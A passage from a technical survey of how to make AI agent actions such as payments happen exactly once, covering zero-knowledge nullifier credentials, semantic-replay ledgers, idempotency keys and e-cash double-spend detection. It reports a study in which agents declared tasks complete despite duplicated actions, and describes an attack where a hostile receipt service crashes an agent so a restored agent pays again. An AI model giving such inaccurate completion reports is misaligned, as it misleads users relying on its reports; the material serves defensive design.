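2. It calculates a *capability commitment*, a hash of the salt together with the agent's identity, the blockchain, the issuing system, a serial index and a hash of the exact payment. It registers this commitment on the blockchain and sends the credential to the agent privately.
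3. The agent hashes the salt to get the nullifier, and makes a zero-knowledge proof that the same salt lies behind the nullifier and the registered commitment.
4. The agent submits the proof and the payment to the *Guard*, a contract that acts as the action gate.

In symbols, with *H* for Ethereum's usual hash function keccak256:

salt = HKDF(issuer secret, agent ‖ system ‖ index)

commitment = *H*(tag₁, salt, agent, chain, system, index, hash of action)

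nullifier = *H*(tag₂, salt)

HKDF is a standard way to derive many keys from one secret. The tags are fixed labels that ensure a hash made for one purpose can't be used for the other.

The Guard checks that the request comes from the account named as executor, that the credential has not expired and is meant for this blockchain, and that the orchestrator has registered the commitment. It also verifies the proof and checks that the requested payment matches the one in the commitment and that the nullifier has not already been recorded. If every check passes, the Guard records the nullifier and makes the payment in the same transaction. A copy of the agent would have the same salt and therefore the same nullifier, so its attempt would fail once that nullifier is recorded.

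Each credential has a new salt, so two payments of the same amount to the same carrier have different nullifiers, while copies of either credential have the same one. Hashing only the action, such as "pay carrier 2,000 dollars", would also stop duplicates, but if the carrier were due that amount every week, the Guard would reject the second week's payment because its nullifier would match the first. Fatonie and colleagues call the issuance the unit of the guarantee. But if the orchestrator reacts to a lost reply by issuing a second credential, like the issuer in the 500-dollar transfer, the Guard will accept both.

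The salt must be new every time, so the draft derives it from an index that only increases. Random salts would work unless the random number generator repeated a value, and nobody would notice the repeat until the Guard rejected an honest agent. The index also gives the orchestrator a numbered record of what it has issued.

The draft uses the hash function keccak256 rather than Poseidon. Poseidon would reduce the computation needed for proofs, but the standard would then have to specify its many parameters in detail. If any of them differed between a Guard and a circuit, the Guard would reject every credential. Fatonie and colleagues prefer to have the agent do the extra computation for keccak256 once per credential.

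### How to destroy a permission without using it

The first version of *Unclonable Agent Execution Credentials via Zero Knowledge Nullifiers* (Fatonie, 2026) promised exactly-once execution. Within about a week, public review found three flaws. Each let an attacker use up a credential so that the action never happened, but none allowed an action to happen twice.

At the time, the Guard had a function named consume, which checked a proof and recorded its nullifier but did not check whether the orchestrator had issued the credential. A reviewer with the username cedricbrown pointed out that an attacker with a stolen salt could use this gap to block a real payment. The attacker would make a new commitment from the salt and an empty action, prove it correctly and submit it. Since the nullifier depends only on the salt, it would match that of the real credential. The Guard would record it and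 then reject the honest agent's 2,000-dollar payment as already spent. The carrier would get nothing, even though the guarantee of at most one payment would still hold. Firdani used eight tests supplied by the reviewer to reproduce the attack on the draft's own code. The Guard now accepts only commitments that the orchestrator has registered.

Stealing a salt was also too easy. The circuit treated it as a private input, but Muhammad noticed that the Guard's code also included it in the transaction data. Ethereum transactions wait in a public queue before the network processes them. Whenever an agent used its credential, anyone watching the queue could have read the salt and used up the credential before the agent's request went through, without breaking into the agent. The revised version leaves the salt out of the transaction.

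Muhammad also saw that registration did not solve the whole problem. A copy of the agent has the salt and the executor's key, so it could pass the registered credential to `consume` and never make the payment. Fatonie and colleagues replaced `consume` with `execute`, which checks the credential, records the nullifier and carries out the action in one atomic step. If the payment fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, including the entry in the nullifier set, and the agent can try again. A recorded nullifier therefore means that the authorized action ran, and the worst a copy can do with the credential is make the same payment early.

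An attacker with a copied credential can still do harm if the orchestrator issued it before anyone decided to use it, say for a purchase that should go ahead only if the price falls. The attacker can make the purchase before the price falls, and the honest agent then finds it already made. But the attacker can't change the amount or the recipient, which is much better than an arbitrary burn.

The authors disagreed about making the combined step compulsory. Many Ethereum accounts use add-on modules built to ERC-7579 or ERC-6900. Such a module returns a verdict and the account then carries out the action itself, whereas ERC-8380 requires the Guard to carry it out. Firdani thought such an intrusive change should be discussed separately. Fatonie replied that if developers could skip the combined step, some deployments could record a nullifier without the action having run. Fatonie's position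 seems right, because the standard's main promise is that a recorded nullifier means the action ran, though the requirement may put off some users. The draft still asks for a formulation that avoids the conflict.

This form of the fix is not available outside a blockchain, because a Guard that called a bank could not undo its nullifier entry and the transfer together. It would have to record the nullifier first, as He and Yu's broker does with its nonces.

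### The copy that gets there first

The revised draft guarantees that an action happens at most once, but not which copy of the agent carries it out. The original agent and an attacker's copy hold the same salt and key, so both can make a valid proof, and the Guard accepts whichever transaction arrives first. The attacker's copy may well be faster, because it doesn't have to wait for a language model to reason about the task. Fatonie and colleagues considered a time lock, but it would only delay the race. They advise keeping the salt where an attacker can't copy it, such as in secure hardware or a separate signing service. This would prevent most of the cloning that the nullifier is meant to handle, although the nullifier would still catch mistakes.

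A collision is also evidence that something has gone wrong. The Guard can't record a rejected attempt in the blockchain's log, because a failed transaction leaves no log entries, so it logs the successful use and answers later attempts with the error CredentialAlreadySpent. According to the draft, if the orchestrator never issued the credential's index, an attacker has a copy of the agent, and if it did, a bug in the orchestrator caused it to issue the index twice.

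This rule seems to get the main case wrong. A copied agent presents a credential that the orchestrator did issue, so the rule would classify the attack as a bug. Now that the Guard rejects unregistered commitments, a collision at an index that nobody issued should rarely occur. The orchestrator would do better to check in its records how many times it issued the index. If it issued the index once, the second attempt came from a copy or from an honest agent that never received a reply.

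The draft also leaves open how much an agent can spend in total. A compromised agent that keeps receiving new credentials can use each of them once and never cause a collision. A reviewer with the username helmymekaoui-web demonstrated the gap on a test network with a gate that limits spending per agent. The legitimate agent spent 0.004 ether, Ethereum's currency. A clone then tried to spend one wei, the smallest possible amount, with a different action, a different salt and an unused nonce. A nullifier set would have accepted both payments, but this gate refused the clone because the agent's budget was gone. Its rule is

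accept only if spent(agent) + amount ≤ cap(agent)

All clones of one agent share the budget, however many credentials they hold. The same reviewer noted that the rule fails if an agent creates other agents, since a parent and child that each stay within their own caps can together exceed the parent's cap. *ERC-8312*, another draft for Ethereum agents, sets one cap across all the permissions a user has granted. It reserves the amount before an action settles and releases it if the action fails. Fatonie and colleagues treat such caps as a separate layer that their standard cannot replace.

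They also state that ERC-8380 hides nothing. The agent's identity, the index, the commitment and the action are all public, so an observer can match each nullifier to the credential it came from. The design may therefore not need a nullifier. The Guard already records every commitment the orchestrator issues. It could mark that record as used and get the same at-most-once guarantee, with an ordinary signature from the executor in place of the proof. The proof adds a second secret, which helps if the operator stores the salt and the executor's key in different places. The nullifier is also the same on every blockchain, which could make it easier to compare spent records between chains later. For a single chain, these benefits are modest given the cost of a zero-knowledge proof. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, also a proposal for Ethereum, makes fuller use of nullifiers.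 It lets agents prove that they hold a credential and prevents them from using it twice, all without revealing their identity.

### ZK-ACE and the use of two records

Wang (2026), in *ZK-ACE*, combines a counter with a set of used values. The protocol is for blockchain accounts in general, whether a person or an agent controls them. An account's identifier is a hash of a secret 256-bit number, the *root*. To authorize an action, the holder proves knowledge of the root, and the proof also covers the action *m*, the blockchain *d* and the next number *n* in the account's sequence. It produces a *replay value*:

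rp = hash(root, context, *m*, *d*, *n*)

The *executor*, the component that carries out actions, stores the next number it expects for each account and a set *U* of all replay values so far. Once the proof has passed, its rule is

accept only if *n* equals the stored number and rp ∉ *U*; on acceptance, increase the stored number by one, add rp to *U* and carry out the action

All of this has to happen in one transaction. Wang proves that if it does, the executor cannot accept the same authorization twice, because by any later attempt the counter has advanced and the replay value is already in the set. The probability of a second acceptance is exactly zero, whereas cryptographic proofs usually show only that such a probability is negligibly small. The result does not cover a crash that undoes only part of the transaction.

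The counter is more necessary than the set of replay values. The replay value depends on the action, so two different actions with the same *n* have different replay values, and the set alone would let both through. The counter stops the second one, and it also stops every exact repeat because an old *n* never matches again. Wang's reference code therefore keeps only the latest replay value for each account, which avoids a set that grows forever. The full set would be useful mainly as a backup, for instance if a fault returned the counter to an earlier number. The drawback, as with any counter, is that the account has to perform its actions strictly in order.

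ZK-ACE provides no anonymity. The identifier, sequence number and replay value are public, so anyone can link an account's actions, and Wang says that hiding them is not a goal. On an Apple M3 Pro laptop chip, a proof took about 15 milliseconds to make and 2.5 to check, but it was 347,094 bytes, more than 5,000 times the size of a common 64-byte signature. Wang therefore reserves the proofs mostly for creating accounts and uses ordinary signatures for everyday transfers.

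An agent would need the root in memory whenever it made a proof, so an attacker who copied the memory then could authorize any action on the account. A stolen ERC-8380 salt would do far less damage because each salt is good for only one action.

The table compares a plain nonce with a nullifier.

| | Plain nonce | Nullifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who can link a use to its authorization | the gate, and usually the issuer | nobody without the secret in Zerocash and Orchard; everyone in ERC-8380 |
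| What stops the holder from choosing a new value | the issuer fixes the nonce in advance | the circuit forces one value per credential |
| What a request contains | a signature, often 64 bytes | a proof; a whole Zerocash transaction is under 1 kilobyte, a ZK-ACE proof 347 |
| Time to check | about 2.5 milliseconds for the signature in Lan and colleagues' gate | under 6 milliseconds in Zerocash, about 2.5 in ZK-ACE |
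| What has to be free of errors | the signature check and the store | the circuit as well, where a flaw can go unnoticed for years |
| How long entries stay | until the authorization expires | usually forever |
| Two copies of one agent | one succeeds, and the gate can't choose which | the same |

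## When an agent retries: what counts as the same action

A coin gets its identity when the bank issues it. Chaum's bank took a dollar from Alice's account before signing each coin, so if she held two coins, she had paid for both and was entitled to spend both. An issuer can create permission tokens for an agent without charging anyone. If a user approves one transfer of 500 dollars, the issuer can create several tokens for that approval, and nobody pays anything until the transfers go through.

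Xu and colleagues call the resulting failure *semantic replay*, in which newly issued tokens let an agent use one authorization instance beyond its limit. Neither a nonce registry nor a nullifier set detects this, because each new token has a new nonce or, as in ERC-8380, a new salt.

Comparing requests is also not enough to tell a retry from a new action. Identical requests can come from separate decisions, as with the carrier's weekly payments, and an agent may reword a request when it retries the same decision after a lost reply.

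### How often agents repeat a request

Xu and colleagues found an overall rate of 39.8 percent for repeated requests, but the rate varied by type of failure. It was 58 percent after a lost acknowledgement, 46 percent after a timeout, 31 percent after an ambiguous result, and 24 percent after a handover or restart. The three model families ranged from 36 to 44 percent, so the pattern is not limited to one of them.

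Before retrying an action, recent models often check whether it has already taken effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 episodes with simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. Agents could usually look up whether an earlier request had taken effect. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of episodes, and two weaker ones in 18 percent. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the duplication rate after failures that a look-up could resolve rose from 4 to 7 percent for the strong models and from 29 to 51 percent for the weak ones.

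The strong models did far worse when a look-up could not help. If the first request was still on its way when the agent checked, they duplicated the action in 56 percent of episodes. If the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74 percent, though the agent saw no error to react to. In 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so a user reading the report would have had no reason to check for duplicates.

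Duplicates also happen outside simulations. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists at least 45 issues reported across 12 agent frameworks, the software that runs agents and connects them to tools. CrewAI users reported that teams of agents ran twice and sent emails again. n8n users reported that retries charged customers again, and a LangGraph maintainer confirmed that tools can run a second time when an agent resumes. Most of the evidence is bug reports and forum posts, and a few concern related problems, such as an undo function that affected other agents. The paper does not estimate how often duplicates occur or what they cost.

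### One record for each decision

To stop semantic replay, the issuer needs a record of the decision that outlasts every token. Xu and colleagues built a system called CapLease around such a record. It first reduces a requested action to four parts:

σ = (user, operation, arguments, resource)

The authorization instance is then

α = (σ, *e*, *b*)

Here *e* identifies the *confirmation event*, when the user approved the action, and *b* is the *budget*, the number of times the action may happen. For the 500-dollar transfer, σ combines the user, the transfer operation, the amount, the recipient, and the account, *e* identifies one tap on "Approve", and *b* is 1.

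CapLease's database, the *ledger*, allows only one record for each combination of σ and *e*. An agent that retries after a lost reply gets the existing record with its remaining budget. If the user approves another 500 dollars to Bob a month later, that approval is a new event and creates a new record.

The identity leaves out the agent, the session and the task. CapLease stores these separately as conditions on who may act, so an agent does not get a new budget by restarting or by handing the job to another agent. When an agent delegates, the ledger reserves part of that agent's budget for the other agent, which prevents the double purchase in Zhou and Zhang's example.

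Each permitted use occupies a *slot* in the record and passes through three states.

1. **Issued.** The ledger has recorded that the agent may act once.
2. **Prepared.** The gate has checked the request against the record and atomically claimed the slot. The ledger also fixes the idempotency key *k* = *H*(record identifier ‖ slot number ‖ tool), where *H* is a hash function.
3. **Committed.** The bank has returned a receipt that contains *k*, and the ledger has recorded it.

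A user can revoke a slot while it is Issued. Once the slot is Prepared, the transfer may already be under way, so CapLease completes it.

The design aims at three limits:

*N*(issue) ≤ *b*,  *N*(admit) ≤ *b*,  *N*(effect) ≤ *b*

*N*(issue) counts the slots the issuer has made available, *N*(admit) counts the slots the gate has let through, and *N*(effect) counts the transfers that took place. The first limit holds because the ledger keeps one record per decision, and the second holds because the change to Prepared is atomic. The third holds only if the bank honours *k*.

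The proof also assumes that the ledger never returns to an earlier state, and that one decision always has the same *e*. The second assumption is easy to violate. Suppose the approval screen freezes, the user taps twice, and the phone generates a new identifier for each tap. The ledger then holds two valid approvals for 500 dollars. CapLease has in effect moved the problem from tokens to confirmations. This is an improvement, because users confirm far less often than agents retry and the confirmation screen can be ordinary code without a language model, but that code must still give each decision only one identifier.

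### CapLease and a plain server ledger

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with other controls on 282 matched workflows. Each workflow included an unauthorized first action, a change to the approved parameters, a request for a new token after the first had been used, and an attempt to reuse the same token. Three published systems, Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, check whether an agent may perform an action. A fourth, SUDP, issues single-use grants, each for one exact operation. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

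| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed parameters | Fresh token | Same token twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Progent | 11.0 | 17.0 | 100 | 100 |
| PACT | 1.4 | 3.2 | 100 | 100 |
| AIRGuard | 1.1 | 2.5 | 100 | 100 |
| SUDP | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Use records alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Authority check + CapLease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server Ledger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

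SUDP is the closest of these to an ordinary nonce registry. It refused every grant presented a second time and accepted every fresh grant for the same approval. The three authority checkers were not designed to count uses, so their failures in the last two columns are little evidence of poor quality.

CapLease gives the agent a signed document that states the terms of the permission. The *Server Ledger*, in the last row, keeps the same records and applies the same transitions, but all the terms stay on the server and the agent holds only a reference to them. It blocked everything that CapLease blocked, both here and in the tests of simultaneous requests, delegation and revocation. An operator can therefore use a database table with one row per approved action and confirmation instead of a new token format, provided that the gate updates the table atomically and no request can bypass the gate.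 The signed document is convenient when separate components have to read the terms.

Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted the system in 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. When the receiving service honoured the key, no action happened twice and no used slot became available again. In separate tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, legitimate agents could use everything the user had allowed, so the ledger's safety did not come from refusing useful work. The three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

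### Recognising a reworded request

The ledger finds an existing record only if the second request produces the same σ as the first. "Send Bob $500" and "transfer 500.00 USD" to Bob's account number must therefore produce the same σ, while a transfer to a different Bob must not. *Canonicalization* means converting each request into a standard form before hashing it. Xu and colleagues tested it on 27 high-risk tools, using 324 pairs of requests with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs wrongly treated as different from 13.9 to 0.9 percent. The rules never treated requests with different effects as the same, although this result is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1 percent.

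If the ledger fails to recognise a repeat, CapLease should not simply pay again, because the user's confirmation covers only the action on the screen. The issuer would have to ask for a new confirmation, which the user may well give, thinking that the first attempt failed. The issuer would also have to ask again if an agent split the 500 dollars into two transfers of 250, since neither matches what the user approved. Mistaking two different actions for the same one is worse, because the gate could then let a transfer to the wrong person pass under Bob's approval. CapLease rejects a request if its meaning is ambiguous.

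Someone has to write and maintain these rules for every tool. Zheng and colleagues propose having a second language model compare the requests instead. After an agent restarts from an earlier state, the model would decide whether the agent's new call means the same as one in the log. If it does, the system would return the old result. If not, the system would block the call until someone explicitly approved a new course of action. This approach would adapt to new tools without extra work, but the model could misjudge a case or be misled by an attacker's wording. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built the system. For payments, where amount, currency and recipient are separate fields, fixed rules seem clearly preferable. A model may be more useful for emails, where two quite different texts can convey the same message.

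Both methods depend on the gate having correct labels for which tools have side effects. When Xu and colleagues mislabelled such tools as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action.

A refusal should also include a reason. On 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 when they got a bare refusal, 37 when they got a structured explanation, and 55 when they got guidance on how to replan.

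### The 500 dollars and a crash

Suppose the ledger has marked the transfer as Prepared and fixed the key *k*. The gate then crashes, either just before it sends the request or just after the bank has moved the money. In either case, when the gate restarts, it finds the entry marked Prepared with no receipt.

If the bank honours idempotency keys, the gate can resend the request with the same *k*, and Bob gets 500 dollars whether or not the first request went through. If the bank ignores the key, resending pays Bob twice if the first request went through, and not resending leaves him unpaid if it didn't.

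| | Crash before the request leaves | Crash after the bank has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Bank honours the key, gate resends | 500 dollars | 500 dollars |
| Bank ignores the key, gate resends | 500 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Bank ignores the key, gate gives up | 0 dollars | 500 dollars |

The gate and the bank cannot update their records in a single transaction, and a better database at the gate does not change that. Reordering the steps only changes which error can occur. For agents that save their progress, *Safe to Resume?* (2026) finds that paying before saving can lead to a duplicate payment, while saving before paying can make the agent skip a payment that never went out.

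Delaying the payment helps somewhat. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back all external effects until it has checked the agent's whole plan, so an agent that changes its plan before that point has not yet paid anybody. Once the system releases the payment, though, it can only audit the result or try to compensate for it.

### Why checking first is not enough

The obvious response to the table is to ask the bank before sending anything again. Li proves that this cannot always work without a key. Take an agent that, whenever its first request is lost, completes the transfer within some time *T*. It must then send a second request within *T*. Now suppose the first request is not lost but slow, and reaches the bank after a delay

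δ > *T* + λ

where λ is the time a completed transfer takes to appear in a look-up. Until the agent resends, every look-up gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. The agent therefore sends the second request, and later the first one arrives as well.

If the bank guarantees that no request stays in transit for longer than, say, two minutes, the agent can wait that long, allow for λ and then check. In Li's test with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the correct result in 99 percent of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait gave the correct result in only 84 percent of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes. Few services publish a limit on transit time. In *FinalityBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, even a query to the authoritative log returns "unknown" while a payment is unsettled, because the payment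 has no outcome yet.

Unreliable look-ups can make agents overconfident. Among the strong models in Li's study, duplicates were less common for services with no look-up (13 percent) than for services with one (28 to 31 percent). When there was no look-up, the agents passed the problem to a human operator in 87 percent of cases, but when there was one, they usually trusted its result, which could not include requests still in transit. A safety layer had a similar effect on one model. After the layer announced that it would check before any identical retry, the model asked the operator less often, and its duplicates from slow requests rose from 50 to 71 percent.

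Some unjustified retries do no harm because the first request was lost. *RetryBench* (2026) still counts them as errors, which seems right for judging an agent, since the same decision would have caused a double payment if the first request had gone through.

### What an idempotency key adds, and who should choose it

With a key, the agent no longer has to work out what happened to its first request. Li's billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe. It returns the original charge when a key is repeated with the same parameters, and an error when the parameters differ. When Li added keys to every service where a repeat could do harm, agents used them in 98 percent of episodes without further instruction. Duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent overall, and from 61 to 9 percent for slow requests.

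The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. None of the 432 retries of slow requests with the original key produced a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both duplicated the action.

An attacker can cause such a change of key. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent generates a random reference number and transfers 500 dollars to Bob. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which crashes the agent with a malformed reply. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent generates a new reference number, the bank finds no match, and Bob gets another 500 dollars. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank that checked for repeated references. The transfer was duplicated in all ten trials with a restore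 and in none of the ten without one. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences on graphics processors can still change its output.

Ordinary code should therefore choose the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the request:

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, content, time bucket)

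A simple retry then gets the same key without any stored state, but the formula can also give one action two keys or two actions the same key. If a time bucket lasts five minutes, an attempt at 10:04 and a retry at 10:06 can fall into different buckets and get different keys. The key also changes if a second agent takes over the job or the same agent rewords the memo. If the user approves two identical payments within one bucket, they share a key and the bank makes only one. CapLease avoids these errors by computing the key from the record of the user's decision, so the key stays the same however often the agent retries, and a new approval always produces a new one. This requires someone to keep that record.

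Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that a draft internet standard for idempotency keys lets each server decide how long to keep them, but does not tell clients how to keep their retries within that period. If a bank keeps keys for 24 hours, a gate that sends a payment on Friday, goes down, and resends it on Monday can pay twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) therefore does not let an agent treat an expired key as permission to start over.

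*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models four protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of permitted steps that lead to a forbidden result. The Agentic Commerce Protocol requires an idempotency key for checkout requests over its ordinary web interface. The key is optional in its version for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that language models use to call tools, so the protection is weakest where a language model is most likely to make the call. In a test of the Machine Payments Protocol, a server accepted a payment and then failed to deliver the goods. A client paid twice if it started over, but only once if it repeated its request with the original credential.

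### The Action Evidence Boundary

Many services accept no key, and for these the gate needs a rule for what to do while it does not know the outcome. *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and not a standard. Schrock wrote it for the company EMILIA Protocol. The task force's page for the first version, from July 2026, lists it as an individual submission with no intended status. The latest revision, of 31 August, describes only one implementation, which comes from the same team.

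Once the gate has verified a request and decided to allow it, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The gate marks the authorization as consumed, or reserves the amount if the permission is a budget. If the store is unavailable or gives an unclear answer, the gate stops here.
2. It writes an intent record with the status DISPATCH_PENDING, which contains a hash of the exact action, an operation identifier and the service that will carry it out. This must be in permanent storage before a single byte of the request leaves.
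3. It sends the request, with an idempotency key if the service supports one.
4. It records the result as EXECUTED, FAILED or INDETERMINATE.

FAILED is as hard to establish as EXECUTED. The gate may record FAILED only if it has authoritative evidence that the action did not happen, such as a signed statement from the bank. A timeout, a lost connection or a crash is not enough evidence, so the result in those cases is INDETERMINATE.

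After a restart, if the gate finds a DISPATCH_PENDING record without a final result, it must also change the record to INDETERMINATE before retrying or releasing anything, because it cannot rule out that it had begun to send. Both crashes in the 500-dollar example lead to this state.

An INDETERMINATE operation stays closed until *reconciliation*, in which the gate must obtain an authenticated answer from the bank and match it to the original operation, including the amount and the recipient. The gate records EXECUTED if the transfer happened and FAILED if the bank establishes that it did not. The old authorization never becomes usable again, but after a FAILED result local policy may permit another attempt, only as a new action that goes through the whole procedure.

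He and Yu's broker for infrastructure changes works much the same way. CapLease is less strict, since it resends a Prepared transfer with the same key and relies on the bank to recognise the repeat. Schrock's rules, read literally, forbid this, because the gate must refuse to reuse the operation identifier of an INDETERMINATE action. CapLease should therefore finish sooner at no extra risk if the bank honours keys. The stricter rule is safer if the key may have expired or nobody has tested whether the bank honours it.

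Schrock's draft only partly addresses semantic replay. It requires each authorization to have a stable *replay unit*, an identifier that stays the same when an agent puts the same permission in a new wrapper or attaches a new retry number. But if the issuer creates two separate tokens for one approval, they count as different unless the token format gives them a common replay unit. The gate could hold the first 500-dollar transfer as INDETERMINATE and still let the second token through. To prevent this, an operator also needs something like CapLease's record of decisions at the issuer.

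### What it costs to stop and ask

If the gate crashes before it sends the request, the bank has no record of the transfer, but under Schrock's rules Bob still has to wait for his money until the bank confirms this. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* warns that a reply of "no such transfer" can be accurate while an older request is still in transit, so that reply may not be enough. The bank would have to cancel the operation identifier, so that a late request would fail, or guarantee a time after which it accepts no old requests. The user may then have to approve the transfer again.

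In Li's experiments, where requests took between 40 seconds and two hours to arrive, an idealised policy that always waited exactly as long as necessary needed 19.5 simulated minutes per episode. Agents needed 1.5 minutes when every service offered keys and software attached them automatically. These figures depend on the delays Li chose, and real banks may be faster or slower. If a service offers neither keys nor a way to query the outcome, the operation stays INDETERMINATE until a person investigates.

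Holding an action for review is probably reasonable for a 500-dollar transfer. It makes less sense for an agent that sends thousands of routine reminders a day, since getting a reminder twice harms a customer less than missing one that is waiting for review. An operator could reasonably reserve the full procedure for actions that are difficult or impossible to undo.

Other actions need no such procedure because repeating them changes nothing. If an agent deletes a file by its permanent identifier and gets no reply, the gate can send the same request again, and at worst the service replies that the file no longer exists. But this works only if the request refers to the same target each time. *Safe to Resume?* warns that agents often use references whose meaning depends on the circumstances, such as "the current timestamp". If the request is to delete "the oldest backup", a retry after a lost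 reply deletes a second backup. The gate has to replace the phrase with a specific file's identifier before the first attempt and use that identifier in every retry.

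## Blocking reuse beforehand or detecting it afterwards

The gates described so far check their spent records before allowing an action. A gate can instead allow the action, log it and leave the search for repeats until later. Designers of digital cash have faced this choice since the 1980s, and *Compact E-Cash* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya, 2006) describes both options. In the *online* setting, the merchant checks each coin with the bank before accepting it. In the *offline* setting, the merchant accepts the coin without contacting the bank and deposits it later, when the bank either honours the payment or identifies the person who spent the coin twice.

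Suppose a customer-service agent is authorized to refund 40 dollars once. An online gate looks up the nonce before it releases the refund. An offline gate checks only the signature and the expiry date, releases the refund, and writes an action record that somebody compares with other gates' records that night. The comparison finds the same duplicates that the online gate would have blocked, but only after the customer has received 80 dollars.

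If every request carries the agent's signature, the log also identifies the agent responsible for the reuse. This was harder in digital cash, because honest payers had to stay anonymous.

### How two payments reveal the payer

Chaum, Fiat and Naor solved this in *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (1990, first presented in 1988) by hiding the payer's account number inside the coin. Alice, the payer, splits her account number into two pieces. One is a random string of bits, and the other has a 1 wherever the random string differs from her account number. If her account number is 1011 and the random string is 0110, the other piece is 1101. Each piece looks random by itself, but together they give 1011.

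A coin contains many such pairs, each with a different random string. When Alice pays Bob, his computer picks one piece from each pair at random, and Alice has to reveal it. These pieces tell Bob nothing about her account. If she spends the coin again at another shop, that shop makes its own random choice. Wherever the two choices differ, the bank receives both pieces of a pair and can work out her account number. With 20 pairs, the chance that two shops make identical choices is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

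The bank also has to check that the pairs in the coin contain Alice's real account number without seeing them. Alice prepares twice as many disguised pairs as the coin needs. The bank picks half of them for her to open and, if those are correct, signs the others unseen. Alice could include one false pair undetected about half the time, but the remaining pairs would still identify her.

In the early 1990s, the cryptographer Stefan Brands designed a version that needed far less memory and computation. Such schemes replace the many pairs with a single equation. Camenisch and colleagues give a simple form of it, which is a straight line:

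*y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁·*x* (mod *q*)

Here *a*₀ is the payer's secret key, *a*₁ is a random number that belongs to the coin, and *x* is a number the merchant picks. The payer answers with *y*. Mod *q* means taking the remainder after division by *q*.

Suppose *q* = 101, *a*₀ = 37 and *a*₁ = 12. If Bob picks *x* = 5, Alice answers 37 + 60 = 97. Bob learns nothing about her key from this answer, because every possible key fits his point with exactly one slope. For example, a key of 2 fits with a slope of 19, since 2 + 95 = 97.

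If Alice spends the coin again and the second merchant picks *x* = 9, she has to answer 37 + 108 = 145, which leaves 44. The bank now has two points on the same line, (5, 97) and (9, 44), and can subtract one from the other:

44 − 97 = *a*₁·(9 − 5), so 48 = 4·*a*₁ (mod 101), and *a*₁ = 12

*a*₀ = 97 − 12·5 = 37

The bank can match these two payments because both show the coin's serial number. In a real scheme, *q* has hundreds of digits or bits, and Alice adds a zero-knowledge proof that her answer lies on the line, because otherwise she could send a random *y*.

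Compact e-cash derives a wallet of coins from two secret seeds, one for the serial numbers and one for the slopes. A wallet of about a thousand coins therefore takes up roughly as much space as one coin in earlier schemes. Spending a coin twice reveals only the payer's public key, which identifies the payer but doesn't let anyone impersonate them. An extended version also lets the bank trace the cheater's other payments.

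The method can also be used outside payments. Okamoto and Ohta's *Disposable Zero-Knowledge Authentications and Their Applications to Untraceable Electronic Cash* applies single use to proofs of identity as well as coins. Camenisch and colleagues note that an organisation could hand out signing rights in the same way. A member could then sign as many as a thousand approvals anonymously, but signing one more would make all of them traceable. The same scheme would suit an agent with a limited number of approvals.

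### Message quotas and anonymous calls to AI services

A *rate-limiting nullifier* uses the same line to limit how many messages someone can send. Suppose each member of an anonymous group may send ten messages an hour. The member's secret key is *a*₀, and each of the ten slots has its own slope. The message determines *x*. If a member uses one slot for two different messages, the two points reveal the key, and the group can exclude that member. *Rate-Limiting Nullifiers for Gasless Sequencer Admission in Ethereum Layer-2 Rollups* (Şen, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as spam protection for networks that process Ethereum transactions in batches, instead of charging a fee for every transaction.

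In February 2026, Davide Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed using these nullifiers to pay for calls to language models. As Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, describe it, a user deposits money in a blockchain contract once and then sends requests that the provider cannot link to the user or to each other. Each request uses a numbered ticket *i*. With *k* for the user's secret key, the user's software calculates

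*a* = hash(*k*, *i*),  *x* = hash(message),  *y* = *k* + *a*·*x*,  nullifier = hash(*a*)

The request contains the message, *x*, *y*, the nullifier and a zero-knowledge proof that the user has a deposit and can afford the ticket. The last condition is

(*i* + 1)·*C* ≤ *D* + *R*

*C* is the maximum price of a call, *D* is the deposit and *R* is the total refunded so far. When a call costs less than *C*, the provider refunds the difference. With a deposit of 100 dollars and a maximum price of 20 cents, the user starts with 500 tickets. If every call costs 5 cents, the deposit covers 1,997 calls with refunds.

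If the provider sees the same nullifier with a different *x*, it can calculate *k* and claim the deposit, which the proposal calls *slashing*. But the provider checks its list of used nullifiers before it answers, so it can also refuse the second request. For a single provider, slashing adds a penalty to an ordinary online check. Slashing matters more when several servers accept the same tickets and compare their lists only later.

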